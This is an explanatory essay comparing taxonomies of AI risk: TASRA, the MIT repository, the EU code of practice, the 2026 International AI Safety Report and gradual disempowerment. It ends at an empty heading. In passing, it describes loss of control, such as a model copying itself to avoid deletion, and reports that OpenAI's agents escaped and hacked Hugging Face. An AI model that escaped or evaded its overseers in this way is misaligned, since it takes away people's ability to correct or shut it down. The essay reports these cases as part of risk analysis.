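Britain's government mentions AI in its main risk register as background to cyberattacks, and in a separate analysis as a chronic risk. Putting all the risks on one list requires choosing how to sort them. Suppose a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. A list sorted by cause would group this crime with a terrorist's use of a chatbot, because both people meant to do harm, while a list sorted by harm would group it with a faulty investment program that accidentally loses the same pensioner's savings.

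### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who worked on AI policy mostly sorted risks by cause, into misuse and accidents. An accident was a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out harm from the situation in which people build and use a technology. They called looking at that situation the structural perspective.

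Their historical example is the railway system of 1914. The timetables for moving armies interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped start and widen the First World War. Yet the trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country track another's nuclear submarines. The second country might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if AI played no part in the fighting.

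A problem is structural, rather than a case of misuse or an accident, if changing one person's behaviour would not greatly reduce the danger because somebody else would soon take the same risk. Governments can address misuse by limiting malicious users' access to AI or punishing them, and engineers can reduce accidents by making systems more reliable. Structural problems need rules or agreements that change everyone's incentives together, which is hardest between countries because no one has authority over them all.

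One event can involve all three causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was an accident, but career and market pressure made it more likely.

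Negligence is also hard to place in this scheme. In the online discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that "accident" needn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that structural risks overlap with the other two kinds, and that a category for risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries. The overlap and vagueness matter less if structure is only a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe intended, but a person who has to assign each case to one category needs firmer rules.

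### Five questions about an AI system's creators

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to supply such rules in *TASRA* (2023). They consider cases where AI has led to harm on the scale of a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. They then ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The first "no" determines the type of risk, and a case belongs to the last type only if all five answers are yes.

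| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating it? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and cause a stock market crash |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test a filter leaks onto the internet |
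| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that its employees say is harming users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation (if yes, 6. State weaponisation) | Someone alters a delivery drone to carry explosives (if yes, an army uses drones for mass killing) |

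In the "flash crash" of 2010, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value within minutes, although people were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Critch and Russell also imagine a much slower and worse version. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and the most automated firms undercut the rest. Eventually a group of mines, factories and freight companies trade mainly with each other and need no people. By the time everyone agrees that these firms are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. No single company intends this outcome, and none could prevent it alone.

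A more ordinary failure in *TASRA* involves an email assistant whose makers reward it whenever a user sends the reply it suggests. Users accept more suggestions when they are nervous, so the assistant learns to warn them that a friend might be jealous or offended. After some years, many people are anxious about writing to each other. The makers wanted the product to have a large effect on society, but they measured how much people used it, not whether it made their lives better.

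In the story about wilful indifference, an automated system tests many small changes to a product and keeps those that attract users. The tests show that users stay if they create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, and an outside auditor investigates, but the system is too opaque for the auditor to prove anything. Critch and Russell propose rules requiring companies to keep their systems understandable. For harms that no single party is responsible for, they want an institution to monitor how systems from many firms interact. To stop criminals from stripping out a program's safety checks, they suggest scrambling its code, though they concede that the most secure methods are still too slow for practical use.

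### Whether the tree covers everything

Critch and Russell call their tree exhaustive because each question has only two answers, so every case must fall somewhere in it. They borrowed the idea from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a machine could fail. They admit that a taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful; for example, one could sort disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

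The tree's main weakness is that its questions concern the creators of an AI system and ignore its users. Suppose a company sells a voice-cloning program to film studios, and fraudsters use it to steal £500 million from pensioners. The company didn't intend any harm, so the case doesn't belong in the criminal branch. It counts as "worse than expected" if the company didn't foresee the fraud, and as "wilful indifference" if it did. The fraudsters don't appear in the classification. The altered delivery drone belongs in the criminal branch only if the person who altered it counts as a creator, which is reasonable for someone who rewrites software but not for someone who merely buys it.

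Some labels are also narrower than the branches they describe. A company falls under "wilful indifference" if it expects its product to pose a substantial risk but doesn't want to hurt anyone. If Anthropic's leaders share Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, and one of their models does great harm, the case would go in this category however much the company had spent on safety. Some critics would agree with that label, but the tree assigns it without anyone examining what the company did.

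Critch and Russell describe the first type as a hedge in case the other five miss something, and it works as one because it includes any technology without a unified creator. But putting a case in this type also ends the questioning early, so nobody asks whether the many creators were careless, knew about the danger or meant well. Answering all five questions about every case would give up to 32 combinations of answers (2⁵), which the tree reduces to six types.

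An AI system that escapes human control has no branch of its own either. It could fall under any of the first four types, depending on who built it and what they expected. Sorting it this way is sensible for a taxonomy of accountability, because a court can fine a company but not a model. The tree is logically exhaustive, but its names are a poor guide to what each branch contains, so someone who fears a machine takeover won't find it among the six names.

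### How the MIT repository gathers other people's lists

A group led by Peter Slattery at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected existing taxonomies of AI risk in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). They complained that writers on AI use one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. A "privacy" risk, for example, could be a chatbot revealing someone's medical records or a government spying on its citizens.

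The researchers found 17,288 articles and screened 7,945 of them, using software that put those most likely to be relevant first so they could stop when relevant articles ran out. They read 91 in full and kept 43. They have since added 31 more that experts and the public recommended. Nine new frameworks added in December 2025 contributed about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, all but five published after 2020. The researchers excluded documents not in English and frameworks that covered only one industry or one kind of risk.

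Some of the frameworks described how a risk arises with little detail on the damage, while others listed kinds of damage without their causes. Slattery and his co-authors couldn't fit both into one scheme, so they made two. For each, they started with a well-known taxonomy, tried to sort a sample of the risks into it, changed whatever didn't fit and tried again. The starting taxonomy for causes came from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the one for harms was a list of the dangers of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind.

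### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy describes each risk by three factors.

| Factor | What it records | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, humans 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | When the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

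"Other" includes risks that arise from people and AI together and risks whose descriptions were too vague to classify. Three factors with three values each give 27 combinations. The most common combination, at 18% of all risks, is a person who causes harm intentionally after deployment, such as the fraudster with the cloned voice. The second most common, at 14%, is an AI system that causes harm unintentionally after deployment, such as a hiring program that turns out to reject women.

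This scheme covers systems that act against their makers' wishes. It counts harm as "intentional" if the harm was simply an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so an AI system can cause intentional harm without malice or consciousness. The published shares for this group add up to about one risk in twelve. The scheme also handles the voice-cloning fraud better than the tree does, because it records the action of the person who caused the harm, whether or not that person built the system.

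But the taxonomy is much less precise about which person was responsible. "Human" can mean a careless engineer, a hurried chief executive, a thief or a general, and a regulator would treat each of them differently. The 42% figure for AI also needs caution, because the researchers classified each risk as its original author had worded it. "AI spreads false information" therefore counts as a risk caused by AI, although a person may have asked for it and a company may have published it. Slattery and his colleagues accept that many risks come from people and AI systems acting together.

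### Seven domains of harm

The second taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The table gives each domain's share of the risks and the share of frameworks that mention it.

| Domain | What it includes | Share of risks | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of groups, abusive content | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
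| Misinformation | False answers, loss of a shared view of reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power, lost jobs, races between developers, weak regulation, pollution | 19% | 77% |
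| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliable or opaque systems | 26% | 78% |

The most common subdomain is unfair discrimination, which appears in 63% of frameworks, followed by the one covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, at 60%. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals appear in 49%, so about half the frameworks leave out the danger that dominated the news in September 2026. The rarest subdomains are the welfare of AI systems (3%, or two documents) and risks from many AI agents interacting (7%). A typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20.

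These figures show what authors have written about, and the repository contains no estimates of how likely or severe the risks are. A subject's share of the risks also depends on how finely authors divide it. Competition between AI developers appears in 21% of frameworks but makes up 1% of the risks, because most authors give it a single entry. Interacting agents appear in a third as many frameworks but make up 3% of the risks, because a few authors split them into many entries.

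Low coverage can also be misleading. Slattery and colleagues credit Critch and Russell's taxonomy with only 4 of the 24 subdomains: cyberattacks and weapons, competitive pressure, failures of governance, and unreliable systems. The count is low because the taxonomy's six types name causes, while the comparison is with a list of harms. Nearly any large-scale harm in the other 20 subdomains could still fit one of the types. For instance, a biased hiring program used by every large employer would count as "worse than expected" if its makers had meant well.

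The domain taxonomy, however, mixes causes with harms. Misuse and an AI system's pursuit of its own goals are causes, while pollution is a harm. No domain is called death or injury, so an engineered virus that killed a million people would belong under malicious actors if terrorists had designed it with AI, but under system safety if an AI system had made it while pursuing a goal of its own.

Slattery and his co-authors acknowledge that the domains overlap. A fake video of a politician, for example, could count as misinformation or as misuse. They placed each risk in the one subdomain that seemed most relevant, usually on a single researcher's judgement, and haven't yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The numbering can also cause confusion, because subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud and scams on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's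 *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

### What developers list and what has gone wrong

The repository mostly records what researchers worry about. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the repository with the risks that developers list and with harms that have already happened. The developers' lists came from "model cards", the descriptions that developers can attach to AI models they share on the website Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risk. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the template, so about 2% of all cards had any real information about risk.

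The researchers used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into the MIT domains. They did the same with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI. After removing duplicates, they had 2,863 distinct risks from the model cards, but they counted all 37,401 mentions for the comparison.

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
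|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about the two remaining domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks they described and 27% of incidents, and system failures made up 37% of risks and 24% of incidents. Developers can observe both when testing a model. Fraud depends on what other people later do with the model, and the cards are vague about it. The card for one video generator warns only that the model "outputs realistic faces" and doesn't mention that a criminal could use such a face to deceive someone.

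Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the recorded incidents. The Australians in the ANU focus groups talked mainly about scams when they discussed AI, so they had identified a large category of recorded harm that developers mostly neglect. Laypeople can be as good as specialists at noticing a harm, particularly when they are its likely victims.

Combining misuse and misinformation is safer because a deepfake can fit under either. Together they make up 14% of developers' risks, 23% of researchers' and 35% of incidents, so the gap remains. The researchers' figures came from an earlier edition of the repository with 967 risks, but the shares in the current edition are within about one percentage point.

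News reports, incident databases and model cards each miss some harms, so they don't show that researchers worry too much about jobs, inequality and the environment. News reports favour sudden events with a clear victim, as Rao and colleagues point out, and may never cover a slow loss of skills. An incident database can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. In the records up to January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of harms. The model cards describe only what people publish on Hugging Face, not the internal records of the companies with the most capable models.

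### A taxonomy for the public

Most of these lists are for specialists. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that existing taxonomies serve practitioners and governments and neglect everyone else. They wanted categories that a journalist, a campaigner or an ordinary citizen could use, because people who don't know what counts as a harm from AI are unlikely to report one or to take part in debates about regulation.

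More than 25 volunteers from various countries and professions began the work in June 2023 and met at least every two weeks. They started from a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, and surveyed about 50 of its users on what they needed. They also asked specialists in law, economics, human rights and other fields for comments. To test the categories, members labelled the same incidents separately, compared their answers, and rewrote the definitions where they disagreed. The resulting taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

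This taxonomy starts from what happened to people, so it is closer to a pure list of harms than the MIT domains are. Rao and her co-authors note that it adds physical and psychological harm, a category in which the virus victims could be counted together. Testing it on real cases was also a good idea, although people who helped write a definition will probably find it clearer than a newcomer would. Its 69 subcategories are a lot to remember.

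The group chose to cover only near-term risks and documented harms. Each category can therefore have a real example, but the taxonomy excludes the dangers that many Americans told pollsters about in September 2026. Slattery and colleagues found that it covers six of their seven domains. The missing domain is AI system safety, failures and limitations, which includes systems that pursue their own goals. A reader who relied on the list written for the public would learn much about wrongful arrests and deepfakes but very little about loss of control.

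### Counting by cause and by harm

Sorting by cause helps decide who should act. The police can pursue a fraudster, a regulator can order a company to repair a faulty product, and governments can negotiate over a race that no company can quit on its own. Sorting by harm shows who needs help and how much. A bank that has to compensate customers needs to know how much money they lost, and a hospital has to treat the injured whether a criminal or a software fault hurt them.

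People usually learn about a harm before they know its cause. In the Uber case, the death was known at once, but it took an investigation to establish why the car hadn't braked. A public reporting system should probably start with the harm and leave the cause open until someone has investigated, because people may otherwise assign blame based on the first guess.

The trouble starts when one list uses both kinds of heading. Suppose a country records 100 incidents, each with one cause and one main harm:

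| | Money lost | People injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Malfunction | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Many actors, no single culprit | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The causes add up to 100, and so do the harms. But suppose an official publishes a list that mixes causes and harms, with the headings "misuse", "malfunction" and "money lost". Its totals are 45, 35 and 65, which add up to 145. The list counts 50 incidents twice, because they involve both lost money and one of the two named causes, and it omits the five injuries with no single culprit. A minister who saw only this list might think financial loss was separate from misuse, even though misuse caused most of it.

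Giving each incident one label of each kind solves this, which is why the MIT repository has two taxonomies. But it also makes the scheme more complex. Combining 27 sets of causes with 24 subdomains gives 648 possible pairs, with fewer than three of the repository's risks per pair on average. That is manageable in a searchable database but far too many for a leaflet, where a table of three or four causes and a few harms would be enough.

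Even a good grid covers only part of a mental model. Its cause categories show who acts and roughly with what aim, and its harm categories show the damage. It leaves out how the cause leads to the harm and what the warning signs are, and it gives only a rough idea of who should respond. "Misuse" and "money lost" would be the right labels for the voice-cloning fraud, but a pensioner wouldn't learn from them to hang up and call the relative back on a number they already have.

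## Official lists of severe AI risks, and the case for including gradual harms

The MIT repository has 24 subdomains of risk, far too many for a company to test for before every release. The European Union lists only four risks for developers of the most advanced models. They are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

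### The EU's four risks

The examples in this table are invented.

| Risk | What the code covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons much easier or more damaging | A small group builds a weapon it couldn't have built without a model's advice |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | A model copies itself to outside computers and avoids deletion |
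| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | Criminals use a model to find and exploit flaws in hundreds of power stations |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | A campaign holds millions of deceptive conversations, each tailored to one voter |

The Commission calls all four "systemic risks". In the AI Act, the term refers to large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities, rather than to systemic harm in the sense of harm with no single attacker or failure behind it. A lone terrorist who made a virus with a model's help would therefore pose a systemic risk under EU law, although most taxonomies would call this misuse.

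To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The case is stronger if the risk grows as models become more capable, grows as they gain users, moves faster than people can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. An engineered epidemic has nearly all of these features. Mass unemployment caused by AI would be slower and wouldn't be the work of a few people, but it could arguably still meet the three required conditions, so the criteria alone don't explain why it is missing from the list.

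For each of the four risks, the developer must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, in case it performs below its ability. Outside evaluators must normally test it too. The developer also defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leaves a safety margin.

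Suppose a company gives 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Ten succeed without AI help, and the company sets the threshold for a tier at 40 successes. With a new model, 28 succeed, but the testers think more skilful prompting could raise that number by half, to 42. The company should therefore treat the model as having reached the tier and add the safeguards it has planned for that level.

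If the risk is still unacceptable, the company may not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Before any release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

Besides the four risks, developers have to consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, drawing on a longer set of examples that includes threats to privacy, mental health, democratic processes and the environment. They have more discretion over these risks, because they judge for themselves whether each one is systemic and can use other criteria if measurable tiers don't suit it. The code also lists interviews and surveys of lay people as ways to gather information, so a developer could use the mental-models method.

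### Eight risks in the international report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a broader list. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They sort eight risks into three categories:

| Category | Risk | Among the EU's four? |
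|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | No |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Yes |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Yes |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with radiological and nuclear weapons added |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems | No |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Yes |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market | No |
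| Systemic risks | Loss of human autonomy | No |

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from the wide use of capable AI across society, which is much closer to systemic harm than the EU's meaning. They also include the scams that dominated the Australian focus groups. The EU's scheme would cover a scam only as manipulation, and only if it targeted a large population or someone powerful.

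Even this list is narrower than the 2025 edition's, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability. It uses evidence from before December 2025, so its judgement that models couldn't yet cause a loss of control predates the escape of OpenAI's agents. The escape is consistent with that judgement, because the report defines loss of control as a situation from which recovery is impossible or extremely costly.

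The paper also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system undermines the people overseeing it. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the results, even though no system has resisted them. The section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and parts of the passive kind appear under autonomy.

Some gradual harms already show up in data. One clinical study found that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Another study found that writers on an online job platform were earning 5.2% less per month four months after ChatGPT's release. The evidence on employment as a whole is mixed. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no overall effect, while several others found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed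 to AI.

Bengio and colleagues call the possibility that such losses could add up to a breakdown of society "highly speculative" and say that methods for measuring it are lacking. Three researchers in their writing group have argued for this possibility in print, so the caution doesn't come only from sceptics.

### Why a regulator keeps the list short

A company can test a model for dangerous knowledge before release because the model either already has that knowledge or doesn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the path from such knowledge to a weapon as linear and first-order, meaning that one step leads to the next and the harm follows directly. A laboratory test of a single model can't reproduce non-linear risks, which involve feedback loops and cascading failures, or second-order risks, which are consequences of consequences, such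 as political unrest after mass unemployment.

The leading companies were already testing for weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, so the EU mostly turned existing practice into a standard and added manipulation to the list of risks. An American framework instead lists the qualities of trustworthy AI without specifying particular risks, while China's separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use.

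Thresholds for individual models also work badly when harm comes from many products together. Suppose a country begins to lose an important skill once 40 million people depend on AI assistants, and ten companies have 5 million dependent users each. The total is 50 million, but each company is far below the threshold and could truthfully report that its product is harmless. Limiting each company to 4 million would cap the total at 40 million, but someone would have to divide up the market, which is a political decision rather than a safety test.

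A short list also suits a small regulator. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, but still wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. If the same unit also had to judge each model's effect on wages, loneliness and public trust, it would probably have to accept the companies' own assessments.

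Manipulation is hard to test because its effect depends on the audience and what else they read. Testers can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts someone's opinion, but not how millions of such conversations would affect an election. The EU still requires measurable tiers for it. A risk can therefore be listed even when a company can test only part of it, which weakens the argument for leaving out gradual harms because they are too hard to test.

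### How one harm makes the next one worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the case for looking at harms together. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will make each other much worse, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. For two harms, A and B, the claim about interaction is:

*harm from A and B together > harm from A alone + harm from B alone*

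Bales starts from a fairly ordinary future in which no single country or company dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system tries to seize the world's resources. The danger in this future comes from harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms.

Suppose cheap AI-written disinformation spreads invented scandals about a country's health ministry. Some people believe the stories, and others stop trusting any news about the ministry, even true news. The ministry loses authority, and its experienced staff start to leave. So far the damage is modest. Then a new disease unrelated to AI arrives, and the ministry asks everyone to take precautions.

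Without precautions, each patient would infect 1.5 others on average. If everyone followed the advice, infections would fall by 60%. Before the disinformation, two-thirds of people would have followed it, which would have cut infections by 40% and left each patient infecting 0.9 others (1.5 × 0.6). Now only a third do, so infections fall by 20% and each patient infects 1.2 others (1.5 × 0.8). Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would have produced about 350 new cases before the disinformation (1,000 × 0.9¹⁰), but now produces about 6,200 (1,000 × 1.2¹⁰). The disinformation would have done little harm in a year without an outbreak, and the ministry could have contained the disease if people had still trusted its advice.

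The chain can continue. Full hospitals have no spare capacity if criminals attack their computers, and people who lose their jobs in the epidemic may be more willing to believe the next invented scandal. Bales describes a similar loop, in which disinformation leads to unemployment, unemployment to alienation, and alienation back to disinformation.

The evidence for these links is uneven. Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity, which shows that one crisis can use up the resources needed for another. But Bales concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

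Inequality could weaken society too. People with no hope of moving up may turn against the political system, while the rich, with private hospitals and guarded homes, may have less reason to fix society's problems. A weakened society would also be less able to resist an AI system that tried to seize control. So even someone who worries only about a machine takeover has reason to care about disinformation and unemployment.

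### Sudden collapse or slow loss of influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, caused by one overwhelming event such as a superintelligent system taking over, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions make society fragile, until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

In Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too occupied with domestic crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario shows how these harms could combine,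 but does not include an estimate of how likely that is.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected, so a collapse in one region didn't bring down the rest, whereas Covid disrupted economies around the world within months. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think that the survivors could never recover.

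Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power gradually, without a final shock. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them directly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

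AI could remove people's influence over the economy. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies to replace their staff, as in Critch and Russell's story of the automated firms. As wages shrink, so does people's influence as customers.

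The same could happen to governments. Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 in revenue by taxing workers' wages and spending, and £20 by taxing company profits. A general strike threatens four-fifths of its income, so it has to listen. If AI does most of the work and the proportions are reversed, a strike threatens only one-fifth. Political scientists have long debated whether oil wealth makes governments less accountable in this way. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so the effect isn't automatic.

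| | Bales | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Some harms weaken society's response to others | Many disruptions make connected systems fragile | Institutions stop needing people |
| Final shock | Not required | Required | Not required |
| What people would notice | One crisis after another | Growing instability, then collapse | Possibly rising prosperity |
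| Worst outcome | Lasting tyranny, control by many AI systems, or an AI takeover | Permanent collapse of civilisation | People who can't influence anything or even meet basic needs |

Gradual disempowerment is especially hard to picture as a threat because it could happen while people prosper. Kulveit and colleagues think people could grow richer for years while their share of economic power falls, and might see nothing to complain about until they had little power left.

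### Whether gradual harms can be tested, traced and contained

Gradual disempowerment is hard to refute because it fits both prosperity and hardship, but it does have a measurable implication, which is that workers' share of national income will fall a long way as AI takes over their tasks. If AI could do most office work and the share stayed near 60% for years, that would be strong evidence against the theory. A fall would be weaker evidence for it, since trade and the market power of large companies can also lower the share.

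The polycrisis model is harder to test because it contains so many possible chains. If a chain has four links and each has a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴). With 20 such independent chains, the chance that at least one holds is about 72%. This result depends largely on how many chains the writer has thought of, and it assumes independence, which real chains lack because they share links. Bales compares tracing these chains to NASA's study of how a mission could fail, which doesn't require proof that it will. That justifies research into the chains, but a regulator would need stronger evidence before making a company responsible for one.

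It is also hard to tell how much of a social change AI caused. In many countries, trust in government was falling and income inequality was rising long before chatbots existed. Researchers can still compare similar countries. If trust fell by ten points in a country where most people use AI and by seven in one where few do, AI might account for about three of the ten points. Such comparisons become harder once nearly everyone uses AI, which is a reason to start measuring early. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. But it is still unclear how these bodies would recognise a dangerous threshold before society had crossed it.

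Some critics fear that the category would be too broad, since almost any problem in a society that uses AI could count as a gradual harm from AI. Kasirzadeh's scenario already includes bioterrorism, deepfakes, unemployment and spying. A stricter rule would admit a harm only if someone can name the mechanism by which AI makes it worse, a measurement that could show it isn't happening, and an institution able to act. Doctors' loss of diagnostic skill would qualify, because a hospital can test its doctors without AI and make them practise, but a claim as broad as "AI is eroding civilisation" would not. The rule would exclude some real harms that nobody can yet measure, but without some limit the list would not help anyone decide what to do first.

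Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different complaint, that these scenarios treat people as bystanders. Jedlička sees only feedback that makes matters worse in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, with no serious opposition to stop it. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that opposition might fail because companies can spend their AI profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. Still, neither paper works through a case in which people resist and succeed. The September 2026 demands for a slowdown suggest that opposition can form within days, but they don't show that it can succeed.

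Opposition wouldn't necessarily make things safer, either. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology does much harm, and gives the example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If Jedlička is right, the public's beliefs about AI are part of the danger.

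### Concentration of power as a disputed category

The official lists treat concentration of power inconsistently. The European Commission mentions it among the wider examples that developers should consider, but not among the four risks they must always assess. A foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by India's technology minister names it as one of the subjects the report covers, but none of the report's eight risks has that title.

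Power is awkward to list as a risk because people can have it without doing damage with it. People also disagree about how much is too much, often depending on who holds it. Bales uses the idea twice, first as a harm that AI may cause by enriching a few people and countries, and then as a possible final catastrophe in which dictators or monopolies keep control indefinitely. Treating these as separate risks would count some of the same danger twice.

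The best reason to include AI-enabled dictatorship is that it can happen when AI systems work perfectly. A ruler who wants to crush a protest today needs thousands of police and soldiers, some of whom may refuse to fire. Obedient machines would remove that check. The models behind them might never escape human control, help terrorists or deceive voters, so a company could satisfy the EU on all four risks and still supply the means for a dictatorship.

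Concentration of power is also different from gradual disempowerment, although both leave most people with less influence. Concentration of power leaves a few people in charge, whereas with gradual disempowerment even company owners and ministers may lose control, because AI systems make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to oversee. A taxonomy that merges the two would hide the fact that their remedies can conflict. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread power among more people, but the new companies would compete harder, which would push them to hand more decisions to machines. Putting all advanced AI under one closely supervised authority would ease that pressure but give the authority enormous power.

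It may help to separate deliberate seizures of power from gradual ones. A general who uses AI to stage a coup is misusing it, and a developer can test whether its model would help plan one. If three companies come to own most of the world's computing power by outselling their rivals, they may have committed no offence, and there may be nothing for a model test to find. Competition authorities and legislatures would have to decide whether to intervene.

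## Five events of 2026 sorted by each taxonomy

Sorting real events under the existing headings makes it easier to judge whether concentration of power, or anything else, needs its own heading. Five events from the second half of 2026 make a fair test because they have so little in common: a theft, a run of computer failures, a halt in AI training, a group of lawsuits and a change in what American students choose to study.

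### The five events

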